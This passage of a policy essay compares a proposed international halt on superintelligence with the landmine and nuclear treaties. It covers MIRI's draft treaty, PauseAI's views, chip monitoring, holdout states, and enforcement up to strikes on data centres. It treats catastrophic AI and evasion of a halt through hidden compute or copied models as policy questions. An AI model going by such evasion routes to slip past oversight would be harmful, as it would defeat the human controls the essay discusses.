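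Stigma could influence AI companies through their staff and investors, and Belgium's ban on investing in cluster munition producers is one possible model. Even so, stigma might not be enough. It has not stopped states outside the landmine treaty from using mines when they thought they needed them, and a single AI developer that ignores it may decide the outcome.

### Where the comparison is weakest

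Surgeons and deminers could show governments the people whom mines had injured. A halt to superintelligence is meant to prevent a catastrophe before it has any victims, so its advocates rely mostly on predictions. A July 2026 essay in the magazine Persuasion, for example, cites warnings from Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies. The ban on blinding laser weapons shows that governments can sometimes act before a weapon has injured many people. MIRI thinks that a crisis or a near miss might change the politics quickly.

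Governments would also be giving up something more valuable. Belgium gave up a weapon that its army had long since stopped using. PauseAI accepts that powerful AI can bring companies a lot of money and countries a lot of power, so it does not expect any of them to pause alone. Governments would also be more tempted to leave an AI treaty. Five European states left the Mine Ban Treaty once they felt threatened, and some soon planned new factories. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by requiring a year's notice, during which the departing state must cooperate in giving up its capacity to build superintelligence. But a government leaving in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate.

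More than 50 states have made anti-personnel mines, while the United States and China lead in AI by a wide margin. An agreement is easier to negotiate with so few leaders, but a refusal by either would be far more damaging.

Armies can count mines and blow them up. A miscount like Belgium's may endanger people but does not undo a ban, whereas a hidden data centre might defeat an AI halt completely. Anyone who obtains a trained model can also copy it. MIRI would therefore monitor hardware, including any cluster with more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, which together cost roughly $500,000. PauseAI warns that training a superintelligence may one day cost only a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. Counting chips would then no longer work. Both groups would also restrict some kinds of research or its publication.

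### How advocates would deal with holdouts

Several advocates would begin with the United States and China. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a summary of a proposed treaty, states that both countries would have to be members for it to work. Some of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027* published a plan in July 2026 for the two countries to slow down together. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Axios (2026), in *First look*, that any delay gives society more time to prepare. On that view, even the one year gained in the example is worth having. MIRI's staged plan starts with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure. The two governments would then warn each other of major training runs, test inspection methods, and only later agree on limits and seek other members.

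Chip controls are the advocates' best answer to a smaller holdout. The companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which would deny non-members the chips and the factories to make them. If this extended B's time from three years to six, a halt by A and C would gain four years instead of one. The mine treaty took customers away from producers outside it, but armed groups could still make mines from local materials. Advanced chips are much harder to improvise. The controls would be weaker against a country that already had large stocks of chips or could make its own, and they would hardly work against the United States, where NVIDIA is based.

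The draft's annotations also explain why the NPT's record would not be good enough. The treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining it, and North Korea did so after leaving. Four exceptions are tolerable if the aim is to limit how many states have a weapon, but not if a single superintelligence can cause the catastrophe.

Advocates would therefore add penalties that neither the Ottawa nor the Oslo treaty contains. The closest landmine parallel is Senator Leahy's 1995 bill, which would have stopped American arms sales to countries that exported mines. MIRI's draft allows trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. If those fail, it allows cyber or military attacks on the facilities concerned. On the book's website, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* argues that saving humanity would justify limited force even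 at the risk of war, and cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025.

That strike is a precedent only for attacking a state without nuclear weapons. Threatening the data centres of the United States, Russia or China would risk the kind of war that the agreement is supposed to prevent. Trade penalties would also do much less to deter a country with a very large economy. The threats would be most credible if the United States and China had already agreed to a halt and made them together.
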